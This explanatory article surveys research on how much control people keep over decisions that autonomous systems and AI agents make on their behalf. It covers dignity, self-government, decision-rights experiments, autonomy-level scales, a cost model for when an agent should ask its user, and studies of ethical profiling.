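# User control over decisions that autonomous systems make on a person's behalf

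## What it means for a system to decide on a person's behalf

User control over autonomous systems is the say a person keeps over what those systems choose and do for her. An autonomous system is software or a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a human directing each one, such as a heating controller, a delivery robot or a driverless car. Many of the newest are AI agents, which run on a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and act through tools such as email, web browsers and payment services. Since at least the 1990s, computer scientists and philosophers have asked which choices a system may make alone and which the person should be able to make, change or take back.

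### Delegated decisions

A delegated decision is a choice that a system makes and acts on for a person. For example, an agent makes a delegated decision when it buys a flight for a traveller, but a website that only ranks flights leaves the decision to the traveller.

A thermostat is about the simplest case. The resident sets it to 20 degrees, and the device decides many times a day whether to run the boiler. She loses very little by leaving this to the device, because she chose the temperature and can change it. A thermostat that learns her habits and picks the temperature itself takes over more, because its settings now balance comfort against the heating bill, and she may not agree with that balance.

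It is less clear whom a care robot's decisions serve. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis et al., 2024) describes nursing home robots that hold short conversations with residents about their health, bring them water and medication, and alert nurses when someone needs help. The robots also log each interaction so that caregivers can check whether a resident took her medicine. Fetching water clearly serves the resident, but the log serves the staff at least as much as it serves her. A resident who wants to keep a skipped pill private might not consider the logging to be done on her behalf.

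Jeremy Caplan, who writes a newsletter about software tools, reports in *How I’m Using AI Agents* (2026) that his AI agents researched and booked train tickets for him during one week in October. Booking a ticket involves several choices: when to leave, how much to pay, whether the ticket is refundable, and which personal details go to the seller. The traveller may have made some of these choices in his instructions, and the agent has to make the rest.

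Deciding on a person's behalf differs from deciding about a person, as institutions do. When a bank's software refuses a loan, it decides on the bank's behalf. The applicant can fairly demand an unbiased assessment and an explanation, but she has no right to set the bank's lending policy. When she delegates a decision to a system, however, the decision should be judged by her own aims, so the fact that it isn't what she wanted is a serious objection in itself.

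Autili and colleagues make a related distinction between the roles people play towards a system. Someone in a proactive role takes the initiative, like a factory worker who teaches a robot arm by showing it the movement. Someone in a reactive role responds to events and prompts, like the nursing-home resident. Someone in a passive role gives little or no input and lives with the outcome, like the paper's example of bank customers whose loans an AI system assesses. These roles do not quite match the distinction between deciding for someone and deciding about her, because a person can be entirely passive towards her own agent, letting it run, and its decisions are still supposed to be hers.

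### A place in the queue

In *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, Paola Inverardi, a computer scientist at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, uses a simple example to show how a person can lose a choice that nobody has forbidden. Software manages a queue of people waiting for a service and takes them in order of arrival, a rule designed to be fair. A woman in the queue would like to give her place to someone older. At a counter she would step back and wave the other person forward, but the software has no option for this, so it holds her place and calls her when her turn comes.

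No law forbids the exchange, and if the two swap, the people around them wait about as long as before. The woman can't swap because the developer had one idea of fairness and built in no way for a user to act on another. Inverardi describes what she wants to do as an expression of her moral disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, in this case to give way when the other person is elderly.

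Inverardi expects readers to find the example artificial, but she replies that digital systems have made procedures more rigid than the law required, and that most people have heard some version of "yes this could be possible, but the system does not allow it". She also disputes that the exchange is technically hard. Even if the software has attached an identifier to each position and already passed the woman's details to the service provider, a digital system can handle the swap if someone designs it to.

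The office decides the order in which it serves people, but each person in line used to decide whether to keep her place. The software now makes that choice for her, the same way every time, so the decision is delegated even though the software needs no intelligence to make it.

### Hard and soft ethics

Designers need a way to tell which choices a system should open up to its users. Inverardi borrows one from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who divides the ethics of digital technology by its relation to the law in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). Hard ethics is the moral reasoning people use to write new regulations or challenge existing ones; in Floridi's phrase, it "makes or shapes the law". Examples include the moral case that helped to end apartheid and the one behind Iceland's requirement that employers prove they pay men and women equally.

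Soft ethics covers the same moral ground but begins after compliance. It concerns what someone ought to do beyond what existing regulation requires, without breaking or trying to change that regulation. Floridi compares the law to the rules of a game, which determine which moves are legal but not which are good. He draws the space of soft ethics as a trapezoid with an open top. The base is what is feasible, which widens as technology improves, and the two sides are legal compliance and human rights. Giving up a place in a queue falls clearly within this space.

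The engineers who adopted these terms changed them. Floridi was writing mostly about how companies and governments might behave better than the law requires. Inverardi claims that soft ethics can also express an individual user's moral preferences, including preferences about privacy. This is a significant change because what a person prefers can differ from what she ought to do, and the terms alone don't settle whether software should serve greedy preferences as faithfully as generous ones.

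The meaning of hard ethics also changed, from the force that shapes the law to the law itself. Inverardi still repeats Floridi's definition, but her example of hard ethics is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for whatever is rooted in legal frameworks and established social norms. Under Floridi's definition, a campaign against an unjust statute is hard ethics, whereas the later usage applies the term to the statute itself. The later meaning is the one that matters for building systems, and it applies from here on. Hard ethics is the set of limits that every system must respect because law or settled social rules require them, and soft ethics is the set of moral choices left to a person or group within those limits.

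A system that treats local law as its hard ethics takes on whatever is wrong with that law. Floridi thought soft ethics was appropriate only where regulation was already morally acceptable, and had the European Union in mind. He thought relying on it in China, North Korea or Russia would be a mistake, and that the United States also needed hard ethics in the original sense, to change its rules.

Inverardi points out that when a user expresses no preference, the system still has to act, and it falls back on hard ethics plus a default soft ethics that its producer chose. First come, first served is one such default. It is reasonable, but it is still the producer's moral choice, and leaving users without a say does not make it neutral.

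### Individual, community and society

The discussion so far has considered one person and one system, but Boltz and colleagues argue that a system has to balance needs, values and ethics at the level of the individual, the community and society. A community may be informal or more organised. Nations and regions also count as communities, but they have the authority to turn shared ethical concerns into rules.

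One example is DAiSY, a robot-assisted triage system for hospital emergency departments. An arriving patient can register with the robot or wait for a nurse. The robot collects medical information such as vital signs, and a planning system uses it in deciding how urgently each patient needs care. A patient may have views about what happens to her data. A clinician, who is also a user, may have views about overtime, or about managers using productivity figures to compare her with her colleagues. Communities have different cultural norms about what is acceptable during an examination. Society sets the laws on triage and data protection.

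The queue example is harder to resolve in an emergency department. Boltz and colleagues want a compassionate patient to be able to give up priority in favour of others, and they work through the case of a patient who yields to elderly patients of similar or lower priority. At an office counter, a generous person loses ten minutes. In an emergency department, she might get worse while she waits, the law on triage may limit what the hospital can let her do, and the number of clinicians is limited. Triage would stop working if individual wishes always prevailed, but if the rules always prevailed, including those that no law requires, patients would have no way to give up their place.

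The triage system also makes both kinds of decision. The priority it assigns is a decision about the patient, but whether to insist on that priority is her own choice, which the system can either carry out or take over. To separate the two, the paper proposes a Connector, software that the patient controls and that represents her preferences, and a Mediator, which enforces hard ethics and works out the trade-offs. It is a vision paper and uses the emergency department to illustrate its design, not to test it.

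### From the missing off switch to the software exoskeleton

Concern about user control predates today's autonomous systems. In *User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) announced a workshop for designers of computer systems on the question "Who Should Control What and When?" They defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Their example was a colleague, "Jim", who had welcomed video-conferencing into his office but found after the first session that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He could not tell whether anyone was still watching or listening, so he fixed an index card to the camera as a flap and sewed a felt bag for the microphone.

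Although Jim's camera made no decisions, it resembles Inverardi's queue in that Jim could no longer choose when to be seen, as he always had, because the designer had not provided for that choice.

By the mid-2010s, a group at the University of L'Aquila and the Gran Sasso Science Institute, including Inverardi, had begun to work on systems that do decide on a person's behalf. Their project, Exosoul, aims to build what they call a software exoskeleton. This personal layer of software would sit between a user and the digital world, and block or adapt interactions that conflict with her own ethics and privacy preferences. According to Autili and colleagues, who all belong to the project, it brings together computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers.

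In 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued a statement on artificial intelligence, robotics and autonomous systems. Inverardi takes from it the principle for engineers that a person must be able to control both the information about her and "the decisions that autonomous systems make on her behalf", and bases this on human dignity.

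The Exosoul group first applied its approach to privacy and then to ethical profiles, which are machine-readable records of a person's moral preferences in different situations. The group's meeting list includes sessions on an ethical profiling questionnaire in autumn 2021 and one on a reference architecture for ethics-aware autonomous systems in November 2025. The 2024 paper by Boltz and colleagues, which Inverardi co-wrote, extended the concern from the individual user to communities and society. During this time, the researchers mostly designed for systems that few people owned.

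### What AI agents do for people in late 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* presented travel booking as something a user could ask its software to do. OpenAI's newer agents, called Dots, also act without a new request each time. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has opened to them. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on December 2 extended them to the $20 plan and to much of Europe. Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct compete with them.

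A user can give a Dot, one of OpenAI's AI agents, a standing assignment such as watching her internet bill, and it will flag a price rise and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which the agent notices that a television bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agent decides by itself what to watch for and when to raise it, but leaves the decision to go ahead to the user. OpenAI is also considering a wider range of errands, and the test tasks in its *LifeVal*, from November 2026, range from finding childcare to managing finances and government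 paperwork.

Those examples come from a vendor, but users have similar stories. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach who has an agent called Fo process her online returns. She used to skip returns because they were annoying, but with Fo she got $250 back. Fo also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she estimates saved her about 40 minutes.

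Buying through agents is still rare. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in the week of Halloween 2026, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of 320 million rides and deliveries combined. DoorDash counted perhaps several hundred agent orders, and Airbnb called its share immaterial. Muse and Dots had been available for about two months at most, and Dots had not yet reached the cheaper plan. The figures also leave out work like Roszak's returns, so they are weak evidence of how much people delegate overall.

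The executives' explanations are plausible, though they deserve some caution because all three companies are building their own AI tools. Ordering an Uber takes a median of 50 seconds, so an agent could save little time. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that 80% of travellers like researching their trips, and that they want to compare homes and decide with the people they are travelling with. An agent that booked them a suitable flat in ten seconds would take away research they enjoy, whereas Roszak gave her agent a chore she had been avoiding.

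## Why people should keep some control, and over which decisions

Megan Roszak was glad to be rid of her returns, while Airbnb's customers, if its chief executive is right, would rather choose their own flats. Enjoying a decision is one reason to keep it. Other reasons concern respect for the person, her ability to run her own life, what the system doesn't know about her, and what she has to answer for, so designers can't decide what to automate just by finding out which decisions people like making. Each of these other reasons supports control over some decisions, but not all.

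### Dignity

*The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* appeals to dignity, which Inverardi, following the European Group on Ethics, defines as the recognition that people are worthy of respect in their dealings with autonomous technologies. She warns that autonomous machines tend to take over the choices that soft ethics leaves to individuals, and that a button for accepting or refusing doesn't restore those choices. For example, web users in Europe have a legal right to consent to cookie profiling or refuse it, but the forms are slow and complicated even for an expert, and often offer only a yes or a no.

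Losing even a small choice can offend a person's dignity. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, ground the duty of respect in a person's capacities. An adult who can form her own values and act on them has a right to do so, and it is wrong to treat her as if she couldn't. People with reduced capacity, such as some nursing home residents, still have a right to take part in governing their own lives. Software is not a moral agent, so the duty of respect falls on the people who design and use it.

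Laitinen and Sahlgren describe the duty as stringent, but they accept that weightier duties can override it and that violations are less serious when the matter is trivial. They borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who contrasts hindering someone's religious practice, which is grave, with stopping a driver at a red light, which interferes with her but hardly affects her autonomy. Dignity is therefore no reason to consult a resident each time the boiler turns on.

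People disagree about which decisions are trivial. Choosing a meal is a small matter to one person and a religious one to another. A designer who settles in advance which decisions are too minor to ask about has made a moral choice for the user, so the user also needs some say in which decisions the system asks about.

### Self-government

According to *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), autonomy, or self-government, requires competence and authenticity. Competence means having the abilities that practical reasoning requires, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity means that a person's motives and values are her own, and that nobody has distorted or illegitimately influenced them.

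AI can weaken people's competence because it gives so few signs of failing that users usually cannot tell when to rely on an answer and when to question it. Other tools give clearer signs. A damaged shovel looks and feels damaged, and radiologists know to pause an MRI scan if the patient doesn't hold her breath, because the scan will be inaccurate. Skills can also fade. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the work unaided. In another study, students wrote better peer reviews with an AI tool, but their comments became shorter and more generic once they lost access to it. That study did not follow the students over time, so it is evidence of dependence more than of lost skill.

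These studies concern decision support, where a person still makes the final choice. People whose agents decide for them get even less practice, so the effect could well be larger, though the studies didn't test this.

Many such losses are harmless, as Buijsman and colleagues accept. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may produce better code with an assistant than she ever did without one. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and to control their own values. Staying competent is a good reason for a person to keep practising the decisions she has to supervise or may one day have to make herself again, but she doesn't need to practise the rest.

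Authenticity raises a different problem. If an agent picks someone's news and suggests her replies to friends for several years, it may partly shape her preferences. Her satisfaction with its choices, even if complete, would then be weak evidence that they reflect preferences of her own.

### What the system does not know

People also have a practical reason to keep some decisions, because the system may not know what they want and has to infer it from records. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes the same problem in criminal justice, where developers want to predict who will commit another crime but only have data on who was arrested or convicted again. A shopping history is similarly flawed because it mixes things a person wanted with presents for other people and purchases she regretted.

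The argument that people should keep control because an agent may not know what they would choose gets weaker as systems improve. If an agent could predict a person's every choice, this argument would no longer apply, although the argument from dignity still would. The agent's ignorance also matters more for some decisions than for others. An agent can learn from a few bookings that someone prefers aisle seats, but it has almost no evidence of what they would choose the first time a friend's wedding clashes with a job interview.

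Even a system that predicts a user's preferences well may not serve her if it works for someone else. Calvo, Peters and colleagues argue in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* that people tend to see algorithms as impartial extensions of themselves, although algorithms often represent the interests of third parties. A platform that sells its users' attention to advertisers serves the users' interests only when doing so also serves the advertisers. An agent that knew its user very well and earned a commission from a shop could do her more harm than one that knew nothing about her.

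### Answering for what the agent does

When an agent sends an email in someone's name, the recipient will hold that person to it. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's view, adults are fully responsible for their actions because they have the capacity for self-determination. Blaming someone for an email she could neither foresee nor stop seems unfair, so a person who has to answer for an agent needs some control over it.

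How much control a person needs depends on the decision. A restaurant owner is responsible for meals she didn't cook because she hired the cook, approved the menu and can close the kitchen. By the same reasoning, a user who chose the agent's tasks, set its limits and can halt it has enough control to be responsible for its routine actions. A few acts, such as resigning or apologizing, require more control because they are supposed to express what the person herself has decided, and an apology she never considered mostly fails to do that.

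### The case for letting go

Calvo and colleagues use self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, which counts an action as autonomous if the person endorses it. On this definition, autonomy is different from independence or being in control, and a person can willingly depend on others. Someone who happily lets an agent run her household may have lost no autonomy, and a designer who forces her to keep control she would rather hand over is also overriding her wishes.

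This objection defeats any rule that people must decide things for themselves, but only if their endorsement is real. Calvo and colleagues require that it be free of pressure, compulsion and deception, and they note that people who willingly took up a technology may still report using it more than they'd like. A user who doesn't know that her agent favours certain shops has not endorsed that. She may also have agreed to let an agent order groceries and find, a year later, that it is answering her mother's messages. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues want people to be able to decide when and in what form they give up autonomy. A person then controls the delegation itself, and can end it, even if she makes none of the individual choices.

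Another objection is that people often decide badly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that decades of research have found that statistical formulas predict job performance, reoffending and medical diagnoses more accurately than people do. This weakens the argument that users should keep control because they know best.

But those are all predictions, which researchers could check against what happened. Nothing that happens later will show whether the woman in the queue should have given up her place. The evidence is a good reason to let software choose the means to an end the person has chosen, such as picking the train that is more likely to arrive on time, but it has much less bearing on which ends to choose. Some decisions involve both. A patient choosing a cancer treatment needs a forecast of survival, which a formula may well do best, and she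 also has to decide how much sickness she will accept to live a few more months.

Control also takes time. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues concede that full control over every part of life is impossible in practice. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, discusses how delegation can free people from dull tasks, and finds a paradox in driverless cars. They could let elderly and disabled people travel when and where they like, but only if the car handles speed, steering and giving way. A passenger who cannot drive would gain more say over where she lives and works, which she would lose if she had to decide when to brake.

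Fossa also warns that a machine may by default take over tasks that a person values and would have liked to do herself. If manufacturers fix how a car distributes risk in an unavoidable crash, they may rule out choices that its passengers could legitimately make. Some philosophers call this moral paternalism. But other people on the road bear part of that risk, so the choice is not the passenger's alone.

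Despite these objections, people still have a claim to control the delegation itself, and to make the decisions that express their values, commit them personally, or depend on something the system cannot know. This claim does not extend to approving every step.

### What people give up to keep a decision

Economists have measured whether people value deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran the original experiment with Swiss participants, and Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated it in France and Japan. The experiment uses two stages to separate the pleasure of deciding from the hope of a better result.

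In the first stage, a player called the principal can keep a decision or hand it to another player, the agent. Whoever decides picks one of two risky projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success. Effort costs the decider money. The principal states the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. If she says 40, she is indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it to an agent who puts in exactly 40.

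In the second stage, the researchers turn the two options she treated as equally good into lotteries, without telling her where the lotteries come from. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, keeping the decision becomes a 50% chance of 195 points and otherwise 75. Handing it over becomes a 40% chance of 190 points and otherwise 100. She then names the smallest guaranteed number of points she would accept in place of each lottery. If she cared only about the payoffs, she would name the same number for both. If she names 140 for the first lottery and 160 for the second, she was giving up 20 points to stay in charge.

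Among 274 principals in France and Japan, the average gap was 19 to 42 points, or 13% to 25%, depending on the country and the version of the game. In France it came to about one euro. The gap was positive for 89% of participants, meaning that they gave something up to keep control. The Swiss figure was 27 points. FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another successful replication by Buffat and colleagues (2023), who confirmed the result for individuals "with remarkable accuracy".

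Ferreira and colleagues also ran a version in which a computer program replaced the agent. French principals still gave up 36.5 points to keep control, and Japanese principals 40.9. Because no other person was involved, the researchers conclude that people want to carry out their own decisions, a motive they call self-reliance. They had expected independence from others and power over others to matter too, but found no good evidence for either. However, the program chose its effort at random, so the finding concerns people's reluctance to leave things to chance. They might be less reluctant to delegate to a competent AI agent.

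In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let participants delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be reluctance to hand a decision to anyone.

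People are much more likely to give up control of a decision when keeping it means thinking about it. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave participants $2.25 for each of a series of investment problems. Participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice, or accept for free the choice of a stranger known for making common choices. They gave up control 31% of the time when they had already made a choice and could pay to keep it, 46% when they had seen the problem before but had to choose again, and 55% when they had to consider the options for the first time.

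These results are compatible if people like having their own decisions carried out but dislike the effort of making them. Pat was a person, so the percentages may not carry over to software. Still, they suggest that an agent should remember what its user decided and apply it until she changes her mind. If she has to decide afresh every time, she may well leave the decision to the agent.

### Algorithms that people can adjust

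Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to get people to use forecasts that were better than their own. In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among people who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could make changes also predicted more accurately and earned more, because more of them used the model.

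A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't adjust them, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% at 5 percentiles, and 68% at 2. In a third study, people who had adjusted the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm for their next forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the main result with a different forecasting task, but this was not an independent replication.

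The studies are a partial answer to the objection that people decide badly, since a little control led people to accept better forecasts than they would have made alone. But people who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles were nearly as willing to use the model as when they could move it by 10, even though a change of 2 makes almost no difference when the model is off by 17.5. A company could therefore win users over with a slider that does next to nothing, so user satisfaction is weak evidence of real control.

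### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Several groups have published scales of how much an agent does by itself. Some borrow from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define their levels by the user's role. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organisation allows it to do.

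| Level | User's role (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) | What the agent may do (Zheng and colleagues) | What the agent must be capable of (Zheng and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator, who directs the agent or approves its actions | Carry out a single task when someone calls it | Perception or simple reasoning |
| 2 | Collaborator, who trades control with the agent | Give advice that people act on | Reasoning that helps people decide |
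| 3 | Consultant, while the agent plans and does most of the work | Carry out a series of steps under supervision | Planning and using tools for tasks that people define |
| 4 | Approver, involved only when the consequences are serious | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step | Planning open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | Observer, who steps in only for emergencies | Run operations under policies that people set beforehand | Running and adapting whole operations |

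The same agent can have different level numbers on different scales. Suppose a shopping agent buys cheap, refundable things freely but asks before any large payment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang would put it at level 4, because its user acts as an approver. Zheng and colleagues would put it at level 3, because its actions must be either approved or reversible. A vendor who advertises a "level 4 agent" therefore tells buyers little unless the vendor also names the scale.

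Zheng and colleagues use separate scales for what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do, because even a skilled employee may need approval to act. They first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level it could be allowed. They then consider possible harm, reversibility and accountability, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even level 1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. The company has used this method to hold a highly capable data engineering agent to a lower level than it could manage. Upgrading a personal agent should therefore leave its permissions unchanged until the user decides to widen them.

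Other parts of the scheme suit a household less well. ExxonMobil answers as an organisation for whatever authority it grants, and it has trained risk advisers, which a private user lacks. A single level also suits a personal agent badly, because the same agent might compare electricity tariffs, cancel a contract and write to a landlord. A user could reasonably want a different amount of control over each task.

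### Sorting decisions

A designer can instead sort individual decisions into those the agent makes alone, those it asks about first, and those it leaves to the person. The arguments above suggest doing this in the following order, though nobody has yet tested the procedure.

1. **Effect on others.** Remove any option that the law forbids or that would do serious harm to someone else. The user cannot authorise these. If another person merely has an interest in the outcome, such as a partner who is coming on the trip, the agent should ask first.
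2. **Moral content.** If the options express different values, leave the decision to the person, unless she has already given an instruction that clearly covers the case.
3. **Stakes and reversibility.** Work out what she would still have lost after undoing the action as far as possible. For a refundable ticket, this is the cancellation fee and some trouble. If the remaining loss is grave, the agent can prepare the options, but she should choose.
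4. **Time available.** If she cannot answer before the moment passes, the agent needs an instruction in advance. Without one, it should take the option that keeps the most possibilities open, and tell her afterwards.
5. **Everything else.** Compare the cost of asking with the loss that asking is likely to prevent.

The designer should consider moral content before money. If the designer compared costs first, the software would always keep the woman's place in the queue, because almost no money is at stake.

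Whether an action can be undone depends heavily on the setting. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes as reversible when the agent saves them to a system that keeps every earlier version, but they don't count an agent's commands to a chemical plant as reversible. Sending an email is also hard to undo, even though it takes only one click.

An example from Inverardi shows how the steps can conflict. Two driverless cars, each with one passenger, approach the same parking space at a shopping mall. By default, the nearer car takes it. The passenger in the other car is in poor health and has chosen to disclose this. The passenger in the nearer car tends to be generous to people in poor health, so her car gives up the space. The choice is a moral one, which is a reason to leave it to her, but the cars have only seconds. She can still make the decision by telling her car in advance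 how she wants it to behave. But both cars are rented, and Inverardi asks how a passenger is supposed to set the ethics of a car she doesn't own.

### When asking is worth it

For the decisions that reach the last step, designers can use an approach that Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed in the late 1990s. The software estimates how likely it is that the user wants an action, then compares the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing. A simplified version uses four quantities: *p*, the chance that the system is right; *L*, the loss if it is wrong; *q*, the chance that the person catches the error when asked; and *c*, the burden of asking her.

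If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, she pays *c*, and an error gets through only when she misses it, so the expected loss is *c* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*L*. The agent should ask when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose that the agent is right 95% of the time, the user catches every error, and answering a question takes her two minutes, worth 0.50 euros at 15 euros an hour. The agent should ask if a mistake would cost more than 10 euros, because asking then saves more than 0.50 euros on average. If a mistake would cost 40 euros, asking saves 0.05 × 40 = 2 euros on average. If it would cost 5 euros, asking saves only 0.25 euros, which is less than the user's time is worth.

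People do not catch every error. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which users followed an AI's recommendations even when these were wrong. As *q* falls, asking becomes less useful:

| Chance that she catches the error (*q*) | Smallest loss that justifies asking | Average saving from asking, for a 40-euro loss | Expected loss that remains despite asking, for a 40-euro loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
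| 1 | 10 euros | 2.00 euros | 0 euros |
| 0.5 | 20 euros | 1.00 euro | 1.00 euro |
| 0.25 | 40 euros | 0.50 euros | 1.50 euros |
| 0.1 | 100 euros | 0.20 euros | 1.80 euros |

At *q* = 0.25, asking about the 40-euro loss breaks even. Below that, the agent should act without asking, even though the action is just as risky as before. But the formula compares only these two options, and a person whose checks are poor may do better to make the decision herself.

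Suppose that deciding for herself costs her 10 euros' worth of time and that she gets it wrong 1% of the time. If she catches 20% of the agent's errors (*q* = 0.2), letting the agent act alone is cheapest for losses under 50 euros, asking her is cheapest between 50 and about 317 euros, and deciding for herself is cheapest above that. If she caught every error, asking would be cheapest for every loss above 10 euros. Careless checking therefore narrows the range in which asking is best, leaving more small decisions to the agent and more large ones to the person.

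The answer also depends on how accurate the estimate of *p* is. If the agent is right 90% of the time and not 95%, the line drops from 10 euros to 5, and the agent will have been acting alone on decisions it should have raised with the user. Buijsman and colleagues note that measuring an AI system's uncertainty remains a serious challenge, and that small changes to an input can produce wildly wrong answers with high confidence. A careful designer would estimate *p* from how often the user has reversed the agent's past decisions of the same kind, and assume a lower figure where there is little history.

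In the calculation so far, the person gains from being asked only when the agent is wrong. If deciding also has a value in itself, *v*, the agent should ask when *q*(1 − *p*)*L* + *v* exceeds *c*. For the 5-euro loss, any *v* above 0.25 euros justifies the question. Unlike the first term, *v* does not shrink as the agent improves, so a person may have reason to keep a decision that the agent would always get right. But *v* can also be negative, as it presumably is for Roszak and her returns.

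Because *v* will differ between choosing a holiday and choosing a bin bag, the one euro that French students gave up in the laboratory should not be used as a general estimate of it. The experiment is more useful for showing where the value comes from. If people want to carry out their own decisions, as Ferreira and colleagues concluded, approving an agent's proposal may satisfy them only partly. Where *v* is high, the agent should find the flats and let the travellers choose.

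## Finding out what the person values

An agent that leaves the choice of flat to the travellers still has to decide which ten flats to show them, so it needs some idea of what they care about. How well the agent knows the user also affects the calculation of when to ask, because it largely determines *p*, the chance that the agent is right. Designers can question the user directly, give her a general survey of values, present her with concrete choices, study her past behaviour, or have a language model predict what she would do.

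### Ways to learn a preference

A person can be asked directly what they value, for example whether they would give up their place in a queue to someone in a wheelchair. Their answer is easy to interpret and easy for them to change. But Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, call it impractical to expect users to give input for every possible situation, since their preferences vary with the context.

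Asking the person to describe themselves in general terms is quick, but it doesn't seem to help much. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which a language model predicted people's answers to a social survey from a short paragraph each had written about their background and personality. The model got 59.7% right, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer.

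General value surveys are more systematic. One of the best known, devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, measures basic values such as benevolence, conformity and hedonism. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) objects that such terms carry approval or disapproval. People tend to assume that benevolence is good, for example, whatever is at stake. A high score for benevolence also doesn't show whether someone would give up her place when she is late for work.

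Concrete scenarios come closer to the decisions an agent has to make. In MIT's Moral Machine experiment, people chose between two actions for a driverless car in an unavoidable accident. Its designers were looking for principles that most people share, but the method can also record what one person would do. However, somebody has to write the scenarios, and the choices remain hypothetical.

Past behaviour consists of choices the person actually made, and collecting it takes none of her time. Decision theorists usually say that someone prefers *x* to *y* if she chooses *x* whenever she could have either. This only works if both options were open to her. The software never let the woman in Inverardi's queue give up her place, so an agent that studied her record would conclude that she prefers to keep it.

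A language model can take any of this material as input and give answers for situations nobody thought to ask the person about. This is its main attraction, but its answers may describe people in general better than they describe that person.

### Virtuous students and opportunists

The Exosoul group's first attempt at ethical profiles started from personality. In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 330 young people at the University of L'Aquila and kept 317 after removing outliers. Their average age was about 20.

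The questionnaire measured idealism (roughly, the belief that one should never harm others), relativism (the belief that right and wrong depend on the situation), honesty and humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, narcissism, and normativism (the researchers' term for respect for law and order). The students also reported how often they did things online such as using a friend's photo without permission, running unlicensed software, or reading a site's privacy policy before registering.

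The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar scores. The analysis suggested two groups, which they named "virtuous" (210 students) and "opportunist" (107). The virtuous students scored higher on idealism, honesty and conscientiousness, and lower on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. To match an existing theory of four moral philosophies, they also divided the students into four groups: legalist (86), sensible (79), opportunist (77) and virtuous (75).

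When the students were divided into two groups, the opportunists reported more privacy violations and more copyright infringement, each by about 0.6 standard deviations, and less caution, by 0.3. But group membership is a weak predictor for any one student. Based on the published statistics, it accounts for about 8% of the variation in privacy violations, 9% in copyright infringement and 2% in caution. Dividing the students into four groups gives similar figures of 7%, 8% and 4%.

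The paper also reports that a statistical check assigned 98% of students to the correct group of the two. But the check used the same seven scores that had defined the groups, so it does not measure how well those scores predict behaviour. The behaviour was also self-reported, and a student who admits to manipulating people may be more willing than others to admit to pirating software.

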